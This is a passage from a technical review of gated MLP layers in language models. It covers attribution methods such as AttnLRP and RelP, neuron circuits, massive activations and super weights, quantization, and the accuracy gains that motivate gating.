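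In transformers, the choice first came up for attention, where the output is an attention weight times a value. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights as constants, which is signal-take-all again. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits products equally, so credit also reaches the queries and keys, the vectors used to compute the attention weights. For an activation function with a single input, it passes all the credit to that input. For Swish, this is the same as treating the sigmoid as a constant.

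In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) applied the half rule to Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a recurrent memory and multiplies the memory's output by a SiLU gate. They showed that gradient times input doubles the credit at this gate. They considered freezing one factor, but chose halving because it preserves the gradient's direction. With the sigmoid frozen, the toy neuron's gradient on (2, 3) is (2.64, 1.76). Halving gives (1.32, 0.88), which points the same way, while freezing the whole gate gives (0, 1.76). In their direct comparison, halving produced better explanations than freezing.

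Arras, Puri and colleagues then compared AttnLRP with a version of LRP that treats attention weights as constant, using about 29,000 sentences in which a model must choose a singular or plural verb. A good method should give the verb's subject a high score. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | AttnLRP | LRP, attention constant | Gradient times input | Random scores |
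|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88% | 69% | 37% | 24% |
| GPT-2 small | 71% | 74% | 26% | 28% |
| BERT base | 78% | 69% | 29% | 8% |

They couldn't explain why the best method differs between model families. Llama has gated MLPs and GPT-2 doesn't, so equal splitting might help most where there are more products to split. But AttnLRP also performed best on BERT, which has no gated MLPs, and it also differs from the other version in how it treats attention.

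### Relevance patching

Most of these methods explain a prediction in terms of input tokens, but mechanistic interpretability needs the same kind of scores for internal components. The standard test is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different prompt and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching approximates this by multiplying the change in activation by the output's gradient, which is much faster but often inaccurate.

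*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the procedure but replaces the gradient with the coefficients that LRP passes back. It freezes attention patterns, normalization divisors and the nonlinear factor of GELU or Swish, and applies the half rule at gates. It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

RelP was tested on sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should predict "Anna". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, and RelP had a correlation of 0.956.

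This result doesn't test the half rule, because GPT-2 has no gated MLPs. RelP also did better on Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have them, but each comparison changed all the rules at once, so the half rule's effect can't be isolated. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) developed the same method at about the same time and applied it to individual neurons. They wanted to know whether a circuit (a small part of a model that accounts for one behavior) needs learned features or can consist of neurons.

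Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". There were four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for finding the circuit and 40 held-out pairs for testing it. For each circuit size, they took the highest-scoring units and set all others to their average activation. Two measures describe the result:

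- **Faithfulness** is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when only the circuit works normally. The ideal is 1.
- **Completeness** is the share that remains when everything except the circuit works normally. The ideal is 0.

Earlier studies often treated the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the argument that the hidden units form a privileged basis.

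With integrated gradients as the scoring method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than features from sparse autoencoders. RelP closed the gap, with about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position) giving nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. It also needed only one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. Neurons remained competitive with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and when the method used only one sentence of each pair.

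These circuits are far smaller than the tens of thousands of neurons per token that inneratom-ai found models need, but the two figures measure different things. Arora and colleagues test one grammatical choice with the other neurons held at their averages, whereas inneratom-ai tests prediction of ordinary text with the other neurons set to zero.

They also contrast with a result from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who reported that in the small ungated model Pythia-70M, about 100 autoencoder features explained most of the same kind of behavior, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The difference may come from the choice of unit or from the model, and no experiment has tested which.

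Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they kept about 100,000 connections and reached over 80% faithfulness. The best version of the scoring method counted only direct effects and blocked credit from passing through neurons in intermediate layers.

#### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A case study used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions about state capitals, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Answering this takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 neurons with high scores for this question. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had used learned features to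 find the same groups in a different model.

Multiplying each group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling one "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. The model therefore uses these neurons, although people chose the groups after seeing the descriptions.

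A full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, uses RelP scores to cluster the neurons automatically and generates a description of each cluster.

#### How much of this is due to the half rule?

The evidence for RelP as a whole is good, but Arora and colleagues support the half rule itself with the completeness proof. Their experiments compare RelP with integrated gradients, so they can't separate the half rule's effect from the effects of the other changes.

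Results at a coarser level are mixed. On a benchmark that scores connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and the plain gradient method both had an average error of 0.08 on Llama 3.1, while the best version of integrated gradients had 0.10.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a much larger gap in some cases when the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers. On four arithmetic tasks, plain gradient times input scored 0.14 each time and AttnLRP scored between 0.72 and 1.19, where higher is better. The two methods were about equal on four subject-verb agreement tasks, so testing only grammar would not have shown the difference.

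### Rewriting a whole model as a linear map

Freezing the entire gate, together with the attention patterns and normalization divisors, makes the whole model linear in its input embeddings. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, used this to write the model's final vector as

$$y = \sum_i J_i\,x_i$$

with one matrix $J_i$ for each input token's embedding $x_i$. Golden tested models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. In 32-bit arithmetic the relative error was about $10^{-6}$. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, did not reproduce the output.

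The matrices had very few important directions, some of which correspond to readable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions matched "most" and "one". The strongest input directions included "bridge" and "Marin", and also some words with no clear link to the prompt.

The map holds only for the input that produced it. For the toy neuron on (2, 3), freezing the gate gives the formula $1.76\,x_2$. This formula gives 5.28 at both (3, 3) and (−1, 3), but the neuron's activation is 8.57 at the first and −0.81 at the second.

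An exact match at a single input is also weak evidence that the map describes the computation, because many linear formulas pass through the same point. The frozen gate gives the toy neuron the weights (0, 1.76), and the half rule gives (1.32, 0.88). Both produce 5.28 on (2, 3), but only the half rule gives the first coordinate any credit. To choose between them, we have to change the input and see which formula predicts the new output better.

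### What equal shares hide

Suppose one component writes (2, 0) and another writes (0, 3). The half rule gives each of them 2.64. But reversing the second component's output changes the activation from 5.28 to −5.28, while reversing the first component's output changes it to −0.72. Readers can't tell from two equal scores in a tracing graph which component opened the gate and which supplied the content.

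The gate and up parts of a single component's score can also cancel. Suppose one component writes (2, −3) and another writes (0, 6), so the stream is again (2, 3). The first component raises the gate reading and lowers the up reading, and its half-rule score is zero. But if we remove it, the gate reading and the activation both fall to zero. Storing the two parts of each score separately would reveal this cancellation, but would take one extra number per connection.

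Freezing the sigmoid causes a different error, which also affects signal-take-all. Suppose a component closes the gate by writing (−6, 0), which moves the stream from (2, 5) to (−4, 5). The activation falls from 8.81 to −0.36, but the half rule gives the component a score of only −0.27, because the frozen sigmoid, at 0.018, scales down everything that passes through the neuron.

Since most gates are closed, components that keep neurons off could be common, and a method that starts from one input will tend to miss them. Comparing two prompts only partly fixes this. RelP multiplies the difference in activation by coefficients from one of the two runs, so a neuron whose gate is closed in that run still passes back almost no credit. Activation patching avoids this problem because it recomputes the gates. A practical compromise is to use RelP to find candidates and patch the most important ones,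 though this will still miss any component that RelP doesn't identify.

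## How do gated layers produce massive activations and super weights?

When a gated neuron's gate is wide open, its activation is close to the product of its two readings, so doubling both readings roughly quadruples it. In many language models, this lets a few neurons in one early layer write massive activations, which are thousands of times larger than the rest of the residual stream. Some models rely on them so heavily that deleting a single weight that helps produce them, called a super weight, turns the output into gibberish.

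### Huge numbers in fixed places

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a residual stream entry whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the layer's median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 entries per layer, and at most four of them qualify.

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest value | Median |
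|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token, first period or newline | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token, delimiters, words like "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B, they first appear in layer 4. Since they appear within one layer, a single computation probably creates them.

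The values of massive activations barely depend on the text. Over 100 passages, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, perplexity stayed at 5.47. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced mean accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm. The model therefore depends on massive activations but uses them as constants, much like the bias terms that most current models leave out.

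### From two large readings to a spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the constants to their origin in Llama and Qwen models. In LLaMA2-7B, the process has six steps:

1. RMS normalization gives every token's vector the same length before the MLP reads it. With 4,096 dimensions, that length is 64 if we fold the learned factors into the weights.
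2. In layer 2, a few neurons have gate and up vectors that point in nearly the same direction. A token whose vector lies along that direction produces two large readings.
3. Swish leaves a large positive gate reading almost unchanged, so the activation is close to the product of the two readings.
4. The down vectors of these neurons have unusually large entries at a few coordinates, so much of the product lands there.
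5. Later layers add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates, so the spike stays in the residual stream.
6. Near the end, one or a few layers write similar amounts with the opposite sign and cancel it.

A made-up example shows how much the product matters. Suppose a neuron's gate and up vectors are the same vector of length 1, and its down vector has an entry of 2 at coordinate 2533. A typical token's vector has length 64 and a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so both readings are about 1, the activation is about 0.73, and the neuron adds about 1.5 to the coordinate. If a token's vector has the same length but a cosine of 0.5 with the gate and up vectors, both readings are 32, the activation is 1,024, and the neuron adds 2,048. The readings grew 32-fold, and the output grew about 1,400-fold. With the same readings, a GELU neuron's output would grow only about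 38-fold.

The eigenvector method for bilinear layers works well on these tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the interaction matrix for every output coordinate of every layer in LLaMA2-7B. The matrices for the spike coordinates were far larger than the others, and only in the layers that create or cancel the spikes. Each had one eigenvalue much larger than the rest, as we would expect when a neuron's gate and up vectors nearly coincide. If $\lambda_k$ is that eigenvalue for coordinate $k$, the layer writes approximately

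$$\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

to the coordinate, where $d$ is the stream's width and $\theta$ is the angle between the token's vector and the eigenvector. The spike coordinates share nearly the same top eigenvector, so one token sets them all off together, in ratios that the eigenvalues fix.

Because a squared reading ignores sign, the formula fails for a vector pointing the opposite way, where the gates of these neurons are closed.

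### Why the first token?

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, whatever text follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this function turns the vector towards the trigger direction. They placed every vocabulary token of seven models in first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations. The few that did not were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed since the start of training. Tokens that produced massive activations in first position rarely did so later in a text.

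Periods and newlines behave much like the first token because early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves. The resemblance may be only partial, since *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) found that the first token and later tokens reach their extreme size through different computations.

### One input coordinate as the trigger

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single coordinate of the MLP's input triggers massive activations. They fed random tokens to Llama-3.2-1B and examined the normalized vectors entering the MLP of layer 2. On the first token of one example, coordinate 894 was 8.8, and every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. On the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.1.

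When the MLP received random vectors, swapping each vector's largest entry into coordinate 894 produced a spike, but swapping it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

The mathematics is short. Let $t$ be the value of input coordinate $i$. As $t$ grows, the terms in $t^2$ outgrow all others, and the layer's output approaches

$$t^2\sum_{n:\,G_{ni}>0} G_{ni}\,U_{ni}\,w_d^{(n)}$$

where $G_{ni}$ and $U_{ni}$ are entry $i$ of neuron $n$'s gate and up vectors. Neurons with a negative gate entry drop out because their gates close. If $t$ is large and negative, the sum covers those neurons instead, so a trigger that works in one direction need not work in the other.

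For coordinate 894, neuron 1417 supplies 99.98% of the terms' total squared length, and its down vector has the same few outliers as the spike. Two or three neurons share the work in the other five models that Mao and colleagues examined:

| Model | Layer | Trigger coordinate and sign | Neurons | Cosine of gate readings before and after Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 310, positive | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 |
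| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717, positive | 2427, 198 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 894, positive | 1417 | 0.86 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2, negative | 0, 2 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626, negative | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395, negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 |

The last column tests the assumption that Swish barely changes a spiking token's gate readings, in which case the cosine would be near 1. Mao and colleagues conclude that this holds only in LLaMA2-7B, and only approximately. But the cosine covers the layer's thousands of gate readings, and only a few neurons create the spike. Those neurons' gates are wide open in both accounts, so both predict that the spike grows with the square of the input. The assumption matters more for the eigenvectors, because an interaction matrix built from all the neurons, including those with closed gates, should describe the Qwen layers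 poorly on the first token.

Another experiment weakens the claim that one coordinate controls the spike. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 on the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The share was 89% at the coordinate's original value of 8.8 and at every value down to −2.5, including zero. It fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. They report that the massive activations persist wherever the attention share stays high, but illustrate this only at +25. If so, the first token can spike without a large value at this coordinate, although a large value is enough to cause a spike.

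Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, describe what happens just before the MLP in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, where the spike emerges. The normalization multiplies some coordinates by large learned factors, and the first token's content is concentrated in those coordinates. Its vector therefore enters the MLP with a much larger norm than other tokens' vectors, and the MLP does most of the remaining amplification. This fits the trigger coordinate of Mao and colleagues, who measured their values after the learned factors were applied. It also fits the shared eigenvector, which includes those factors because Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold them into the weights.

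After layer 7, the first token's vector keeps almost the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input.

### Is gating the cause?

Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that gated linear units cause massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time.

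| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| GELU | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| One linear layer in place of each MLP | 12.5 | 688 |
| Attention blocks in place of MLPs | 10.8 | 637 |
| SwiGLU, with each block's output normalized too | 9.8 | 520 |
| SwiGLU, with a bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 153 |
| SwiGLU, with output normalization and input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |

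Massive activations appeared with every type of block. SwiGLU and GELU layers produced them in one step, while linear and attention blocks built up smaller ones over several layers. The difference between SwiGLU and GELU is too small to mean much, since changing the training settings moved the SwiGLU figure between 1,447 and 12,275. A gated layer can produce a massive activation efficiently by multiplying two readings of its input, but a GELU layer can apparently learn large enough weights to produce one without that multiplication. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found massive activations in GPT-2, which has no gated layers.

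Normalization matters more. Most current models normalize only a block's input, so nothing limits the size of its output. Normalizing the output as well reduced the spike by 86% and slightly improved perplexity.

Gemma 2 has gated layers and this extra normalization. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) zeroed Gemma 2's entire gate and up matrices in the early layer it searched for massive weights, with no noticeable loss in accuracy.

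### The link to attention sinks

An attention head's weights over the visible tokens must add up to 1, so even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere. It often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. Massive activations make sinks easy to form. Normalization divides the spiking token's vector by its own large size, leaving little except the spike coordinates. The next layer therefore receives nearly identical vectors for all spiking tokens, and a head can learn to favor that one vector. In Qwen3-4B, the sinks begin in the layer right after the spike. The two phenomena can still occur separately. In the retrained models, the changes to normalization removed most of the spike, but a measure of how common sinks are stayed between 42% and 61%, against 46% in the baseline. Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 left a spike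 of 38,470 but lowered the sink measure to 13%. Gated attention, which Qwen3-Next uses, reduces both. It puts a gate on the attention output, separate from the MLP's gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that it cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that a version whose heads share one gate value also shrinks the activations but leaves 30.1% of attention on the first token.

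### How training sets the size

The index of a spike coordinate is arbitrary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed. The runs had no top-three coordinates in common. In the run the paper followed, the final top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

This is odd because the architecture does not single out the residual stream's axes as it does an MLP layer's neurons. McClendon and colleagues favor an earlier explanation by Elhage and colleagues, which attributes the alignment to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so it treats the coordinate axes as special.

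The size of the spike depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A spike grows while the training updates push its weights up faster than decay pulls them down. McClendon and colleagues model the push as $c/m$, where $m$ is the size of the spike and $c$ a constant, and the pull as $\lambda m$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. The two balance at

$$m_{peak} = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

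so four times as much decay should halve the peak. In a series of small models, the measured peaks did scale with $\lambda$ to a power of −0.51 to −0.57. This is not an independent prediction, however, because they chose the form $c/m$ to match the measured exponent.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment that continued training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The typical size of the residual stream's entries kept rising without decay but shrank by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. With decay, the massive activation levelled off but did not shrink. Results from the retrained 7B models are consistent with this. Their largest activation was 12,275 without weight decay and 3,818 with it, and doubling the training to 200 billion tokens lowered it to 1,848.

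As training continues, the spike also concentrates in fewer coordinates. In Pythia-410m, the top three coordinates grew from 55% of the first token's squared length at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training, while others that had been nearly as large shrank. The remaining three compensate for one another. Removing any one lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

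Pythia models have ungated GELU layers, so this life cycle isn't specific to gated layers. McClendon and colleagues couldn't explain why some large coordinates persist and others fade.

### A single weight that breaks the model

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deleted one weight from Llama-7B, the entry in row 3968 and column 7003 of $W_{down}$ in the third layer. This entry sets how much neuron 7003 writes to coordinate 3968.

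| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy, seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Delete this one weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Delete the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Delete the weight, restore the massive activation | 50.1% | 721 |

Yu and colleagues call such an entry a super weight. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability. After the super weight is deleted, the model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. The deletion generally shifts probability to common words and punctuation.

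The last row of the table shows that the massive activation accounts for less than half of the lost accuracy. The super weight is used on every token, so restoring one large value on one token doesn't repair the rest.

Most models Yu and colleagues searched have one to three super weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. All the super weights they found are in $W_{down}$, usually in an early layer. In every model they list except Phi-3-mini, the super weights all lie in one row, so they connect different neurons to the same coordinate. Phi-3-mini's six come from two neurons, each with super weights at the same three coordinates. Instruction-tuned versions of two models kept their super weights in the same positions.

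### Five neurons instead of one weight

Oh, Shin, and Oh trace the problem to the other two matrices, $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$. They gave the model only its beginning-of-text token, found the layer where the spike starts, and ranked that layer's neurons by activation size. They call the top neurons' rows of these matrices "massive weights". In Llama-3-8B, the top five neurons have 40,960 such weights, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters.

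In one experiment they zeroed the rows of the top five neurons in the layer's two matrices, and in another they zeroed all the other rows. The table shows mean accuracy on five tests, with mean perplexity on three datasets in brackets.

| Model | Layer | Intact | Top five zeroed | Only top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 of 32 | 73.0% (8.2) | 39.4% (123) | 71.0% (21) |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 80 | 80.1% (5.4) | 38.9% (7,707) | 59.4% (6.9) |
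| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 of 126 | 81.3% (3.6) | 38.1% (1,135) | 76.4% (5.8) |

Oh, Shin and Oh call the damage in the last column relatively minor. It is minor compared with the collapse in the column before it, but perplexity more than doubled in the 8B model, so the layer's other neurons do matter.

Other model families are less fragile. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, performed considerably worse but didn't collapse when the top 50 neurons of one expert were zeroed. In the layer with the massive weights, Mixtral's router sends the beginning-of-text token almost entirely to that expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many open mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on a very small number of experts.

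### Which matrix is responsible?

The two papers describe the same kind of neuron. Zeroing a neuron's rows in $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$ removes it by setting its activation to zero on every token, while deleting a super weight only stops the neuron from writing to one coordinate.

Three groups using different methods on LLaMA2-7B found results that point to the same neuron. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list is at row 2533, column 7890 of $W_{down}$ in layer 2. Coordinate 2533 is one of the two where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations, and neuron 7890 is one of the two that Mao and colleagues identified as carrying the spike.

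Which matrix contains the outlier is partly arbitrary, because we can shrink a neuron's down vector and lengthen its up vector by the same factor without changing the neuron's output. This would replace the outlier in $W_{down}$ with large weights in $W_{up}$. It therefore makes more sense to attribute the spike to the neuron than to any one matrix.

### What later tests changed

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions and found that removing the weights at the published positions still caused collapse in all five models they tested. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, apparently because a model that can no longer write text can still pick the most likely of four answers.

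In five other models, they picked the largest weights instead, and deleting these had no measurable effect. This test doesn't support their conclusion that super weights aren't universal, because Yu and colleagues identified super weights by the activations those weights cause, not by their size. Llama-3.2-1B is one of the five models, yet Mao and colleagues found a single neuron in it that produces the spike.

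Subramanian and colleagues also tried to finetune OLMo-1B by training only its largest weights. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, which is chance, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen entries of $W_{down}$ instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. They call the largest weights super weights, but OLMo-1B has only two known super weights, so most of the weights they selected for size are just large.

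A model can also learn to depend less on its massive weights. Oh, Shin and Oh finetuned Llama-3-8B while randomly switching off its massive weights, less often as training went on. With its top three neurons zeroed, the resulting model scored 72.7%, compared with 40.3% for a model finetuned in the usual way. This was the best of their four comparisons, and in another the score rose only from 40.4% to 47.7%. The rest of the network may therefore have learned to rely on the spike, and finetuning can partly undo that reliance in some cases.

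### Rounding a model's numbers

Massive activations are a problem for quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster and uses less memory. The simplest method divides the range between the smallest and largest value into equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest one. The 8-bit formula that Yu and colleagues use has 127 steps. In LLaMA2-7B's residual stream, the range runs from about −1,507 to 2,557, so each step is 32 wide. About 99% of the entries are smaller than 1.1 in absolute value, so they would all round to the same number.

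Earlier methods stored hundreds of thousands of outlying weights at higher precision, which slows the hardware down. Yu and colleagues hold out only the super weights and massive activations and put them back after rounding. They report that this makes simple rounding of activations competitive with SmoothQuant, an established method. It also lets simple rounding of weights work on much larger blocks of numbers. Wang and colleagues also used their analysis of high-norm tokens to improve quantization.

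Developers who train their own models can avoid most of the problem by normalizing each block's output too.

### Finding the neurons without running text

A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Yu and colleagues deleted 7,000 weights from Llama-7B, some of them larger than the super weight, and the model barely changed. Part of the reason is that a neuron's vectors can be rescaled in ways that leave the layer's output unchanged.

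Measures that combine all three vectors do better. The interaction matrices that identified LLaMA2-7B's spike coordinates came from the weights alone. In Llama-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues computed the $t^2$ formula for all 2,048 input coordinates of the layer 2 MLP, and coordinate 894 ranked first for how strongly the sum concentrates on a single neuron. Wang and colleagues report that the leading singular direction of a layer's linear approximation predicts the sudden growth. In the first two cases, however, the researchers already knew from activations which layer or coordinates to look for. Mao and colleagues, for example, had found the trigger coordinates by comparing the MLP's input on the first and second tokens.

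Yu and colleagues' procedure for finding super weights needs one run of the model on any prompt, although they call it data-free. They look for the layer where both the input and the output of $W_{down}$ contain a huge value. The position of the input spike gives the super weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. They delete that weight and repeat until the spikes have mostly disappeared. One prompt is probably enough, because when Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes every time.

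An analyst can check every possible input at the first position, because the first token's vector depends only on which token it is. In LLaMA2-7B, this means running each of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens by itself. This check isn't practical for periods and newlines later in a text, because their vectors also depend on the tokens before them.

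## What does gating buy, and what does it cost the interpreter?

Developers chose gating because gated models predict text slightly better than ungated models of the same size. Massive activations don't explain the choice, since GELU layers can learn to write them too.

### The gain in loss

Shazeer trained eight versions of the same encoder-decoder transformer to fill in missing stretches of web text, each with a different kind of MLP layer. All eight had the same number of parameters and did the same amount of arithmetic.

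| MLP layer | Gated | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | no | 1.683 |
| GELU | no | 1.679 |
| ReLU | no | 1.677 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | yes | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | yes | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | yes | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | yes | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | yes | 1.633 |

The SwiGLU model's loss was 0.041 below the ReLU model's, which means about 4% more probability on the correct token. The standard deviation of the loss across repeated shorter runs of each design was at most 0.010, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

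Swish without a gate did slightly worse than ReLU, while the bilinear layer achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from the multiplication, the part of the layer that a tensor can describe exactly.

Google researchers repeated the comparison on models with 223 million parameters in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). SwiGLU reached a final loss of 1.806, compared with 1.865 for the standard layer, but trained about 2% slower. Results on later tasks were less consistent. ReGLU also lowered the loss, but its score on one question-answering test fell from 24.6 to 22.0.

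Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, found a much smaller gain while designing BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter test models on 112 billion tokens and measured average accuracy on 27 tasks, where guessing gives 33.3%. SwiGLU scored 42.95% and GELU 42.79%. Training the GELU model on 250 billion tokens raised its score to 43.12%, a gain twice as large as the one from gating. They didn't report how much scores varied between runs for this comparison, so the 0.16-point gap between SwiGLU and GELU could be noise.

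BLOOM uses GELU because SwiGLU ran more slowly in early tests. Le Scao and colleagues later traced most of the slowdown to the gated layer's width of 5,456 neurons, which doesn't divide evenly among a GPU's processing units. They recommended SwiGLU for future models.

Gated layers may also store fewer rare facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) tests models on synthetic tasks that each isolate one ability. Gated layers did slightly better on reasoning-heavy tasks, but the paper cites a finding that they store about 30% less knowledge when each fact appears 100 times in training, because they learn more slowly. An earlier paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found almost no difference between Llama and GPT-2 designs when each fact appeared 1,000 times.

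### Parabolas instead of straight lines

Queiruga explains the advantage mathematically, using the fact that ReGLU layers are piecewise quadratic. For a scalar input $x$, a layer of $n$ ReLU neurons can form a curve from about $n$ straight pieces, while a ReGLU layer can form one from about $n$ parabolic pieces.

The function $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1 is the extreme case of gating's advantage. One ReGLU neuron that reads $x$ in both branches computes it exactly. A piecewise-linear approximation with ten equal-width segments whose endpoints lie on the curve has a root-mean-square error of about 0.0018, and one with twenty segments has a quarter of that error.

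For a general smooth function $f$, Queiruga constructs the weights by hand. The gates open at evenly spaced points a distance $h = 1/n$ apart, so each piece of the curve brings in one new neuron, and its weights can be solved from left to right. A straight piece can match the function's values at both ends but not its curvature, so the error depends on the second derivative. A gated neuron has enough free weights to match the curvature too, which leaves an error that depends on the third derivative:

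$$\text{error}_{\mathrm{ReLU}} \approx \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{120}}\,h^2, \qquad \text{error}_{\mathrm{ReGLU}} \approx \frac{C_3}{\sqrt{945/2}}\,h^3$$

$C_2$ and $C_3$ bound the size of the second and third derivatives. The number of parameters is proportional to $n$, so doubling the parameters divides the error by four in the ungated layer and by eight in the gated one.

Queiruga then trained layers of 1 to 50 neurons on one smooth curve, and the measured exponents were close to −2 and −3. On problems with more inputs, both were much smaller:

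| Problem | Inputs | Ungated exponent | Gated exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 1 | −2.13 | −3.08 |
| $\sin(4x)\sin(4y)$ | 2 | −0.91 | −1.55 |
| Synthetic benchmark (Friedman 1) | 5 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Airfoil measurements | 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| California house prices | 8 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Queiruga expects the exponent to shrink in proportion to the number of inputs. At Muse Glimmer's stream width of 6,656, with an exponent of $-3/6{,}656$, doubling the neurons would lower the error by only 0.03%. The argument can still matter if each neuron's task involves only a few directions of the stream. Queiruga also warns that the functions inside real models may not be smooth enough, and that the effect may not dominate in large models.

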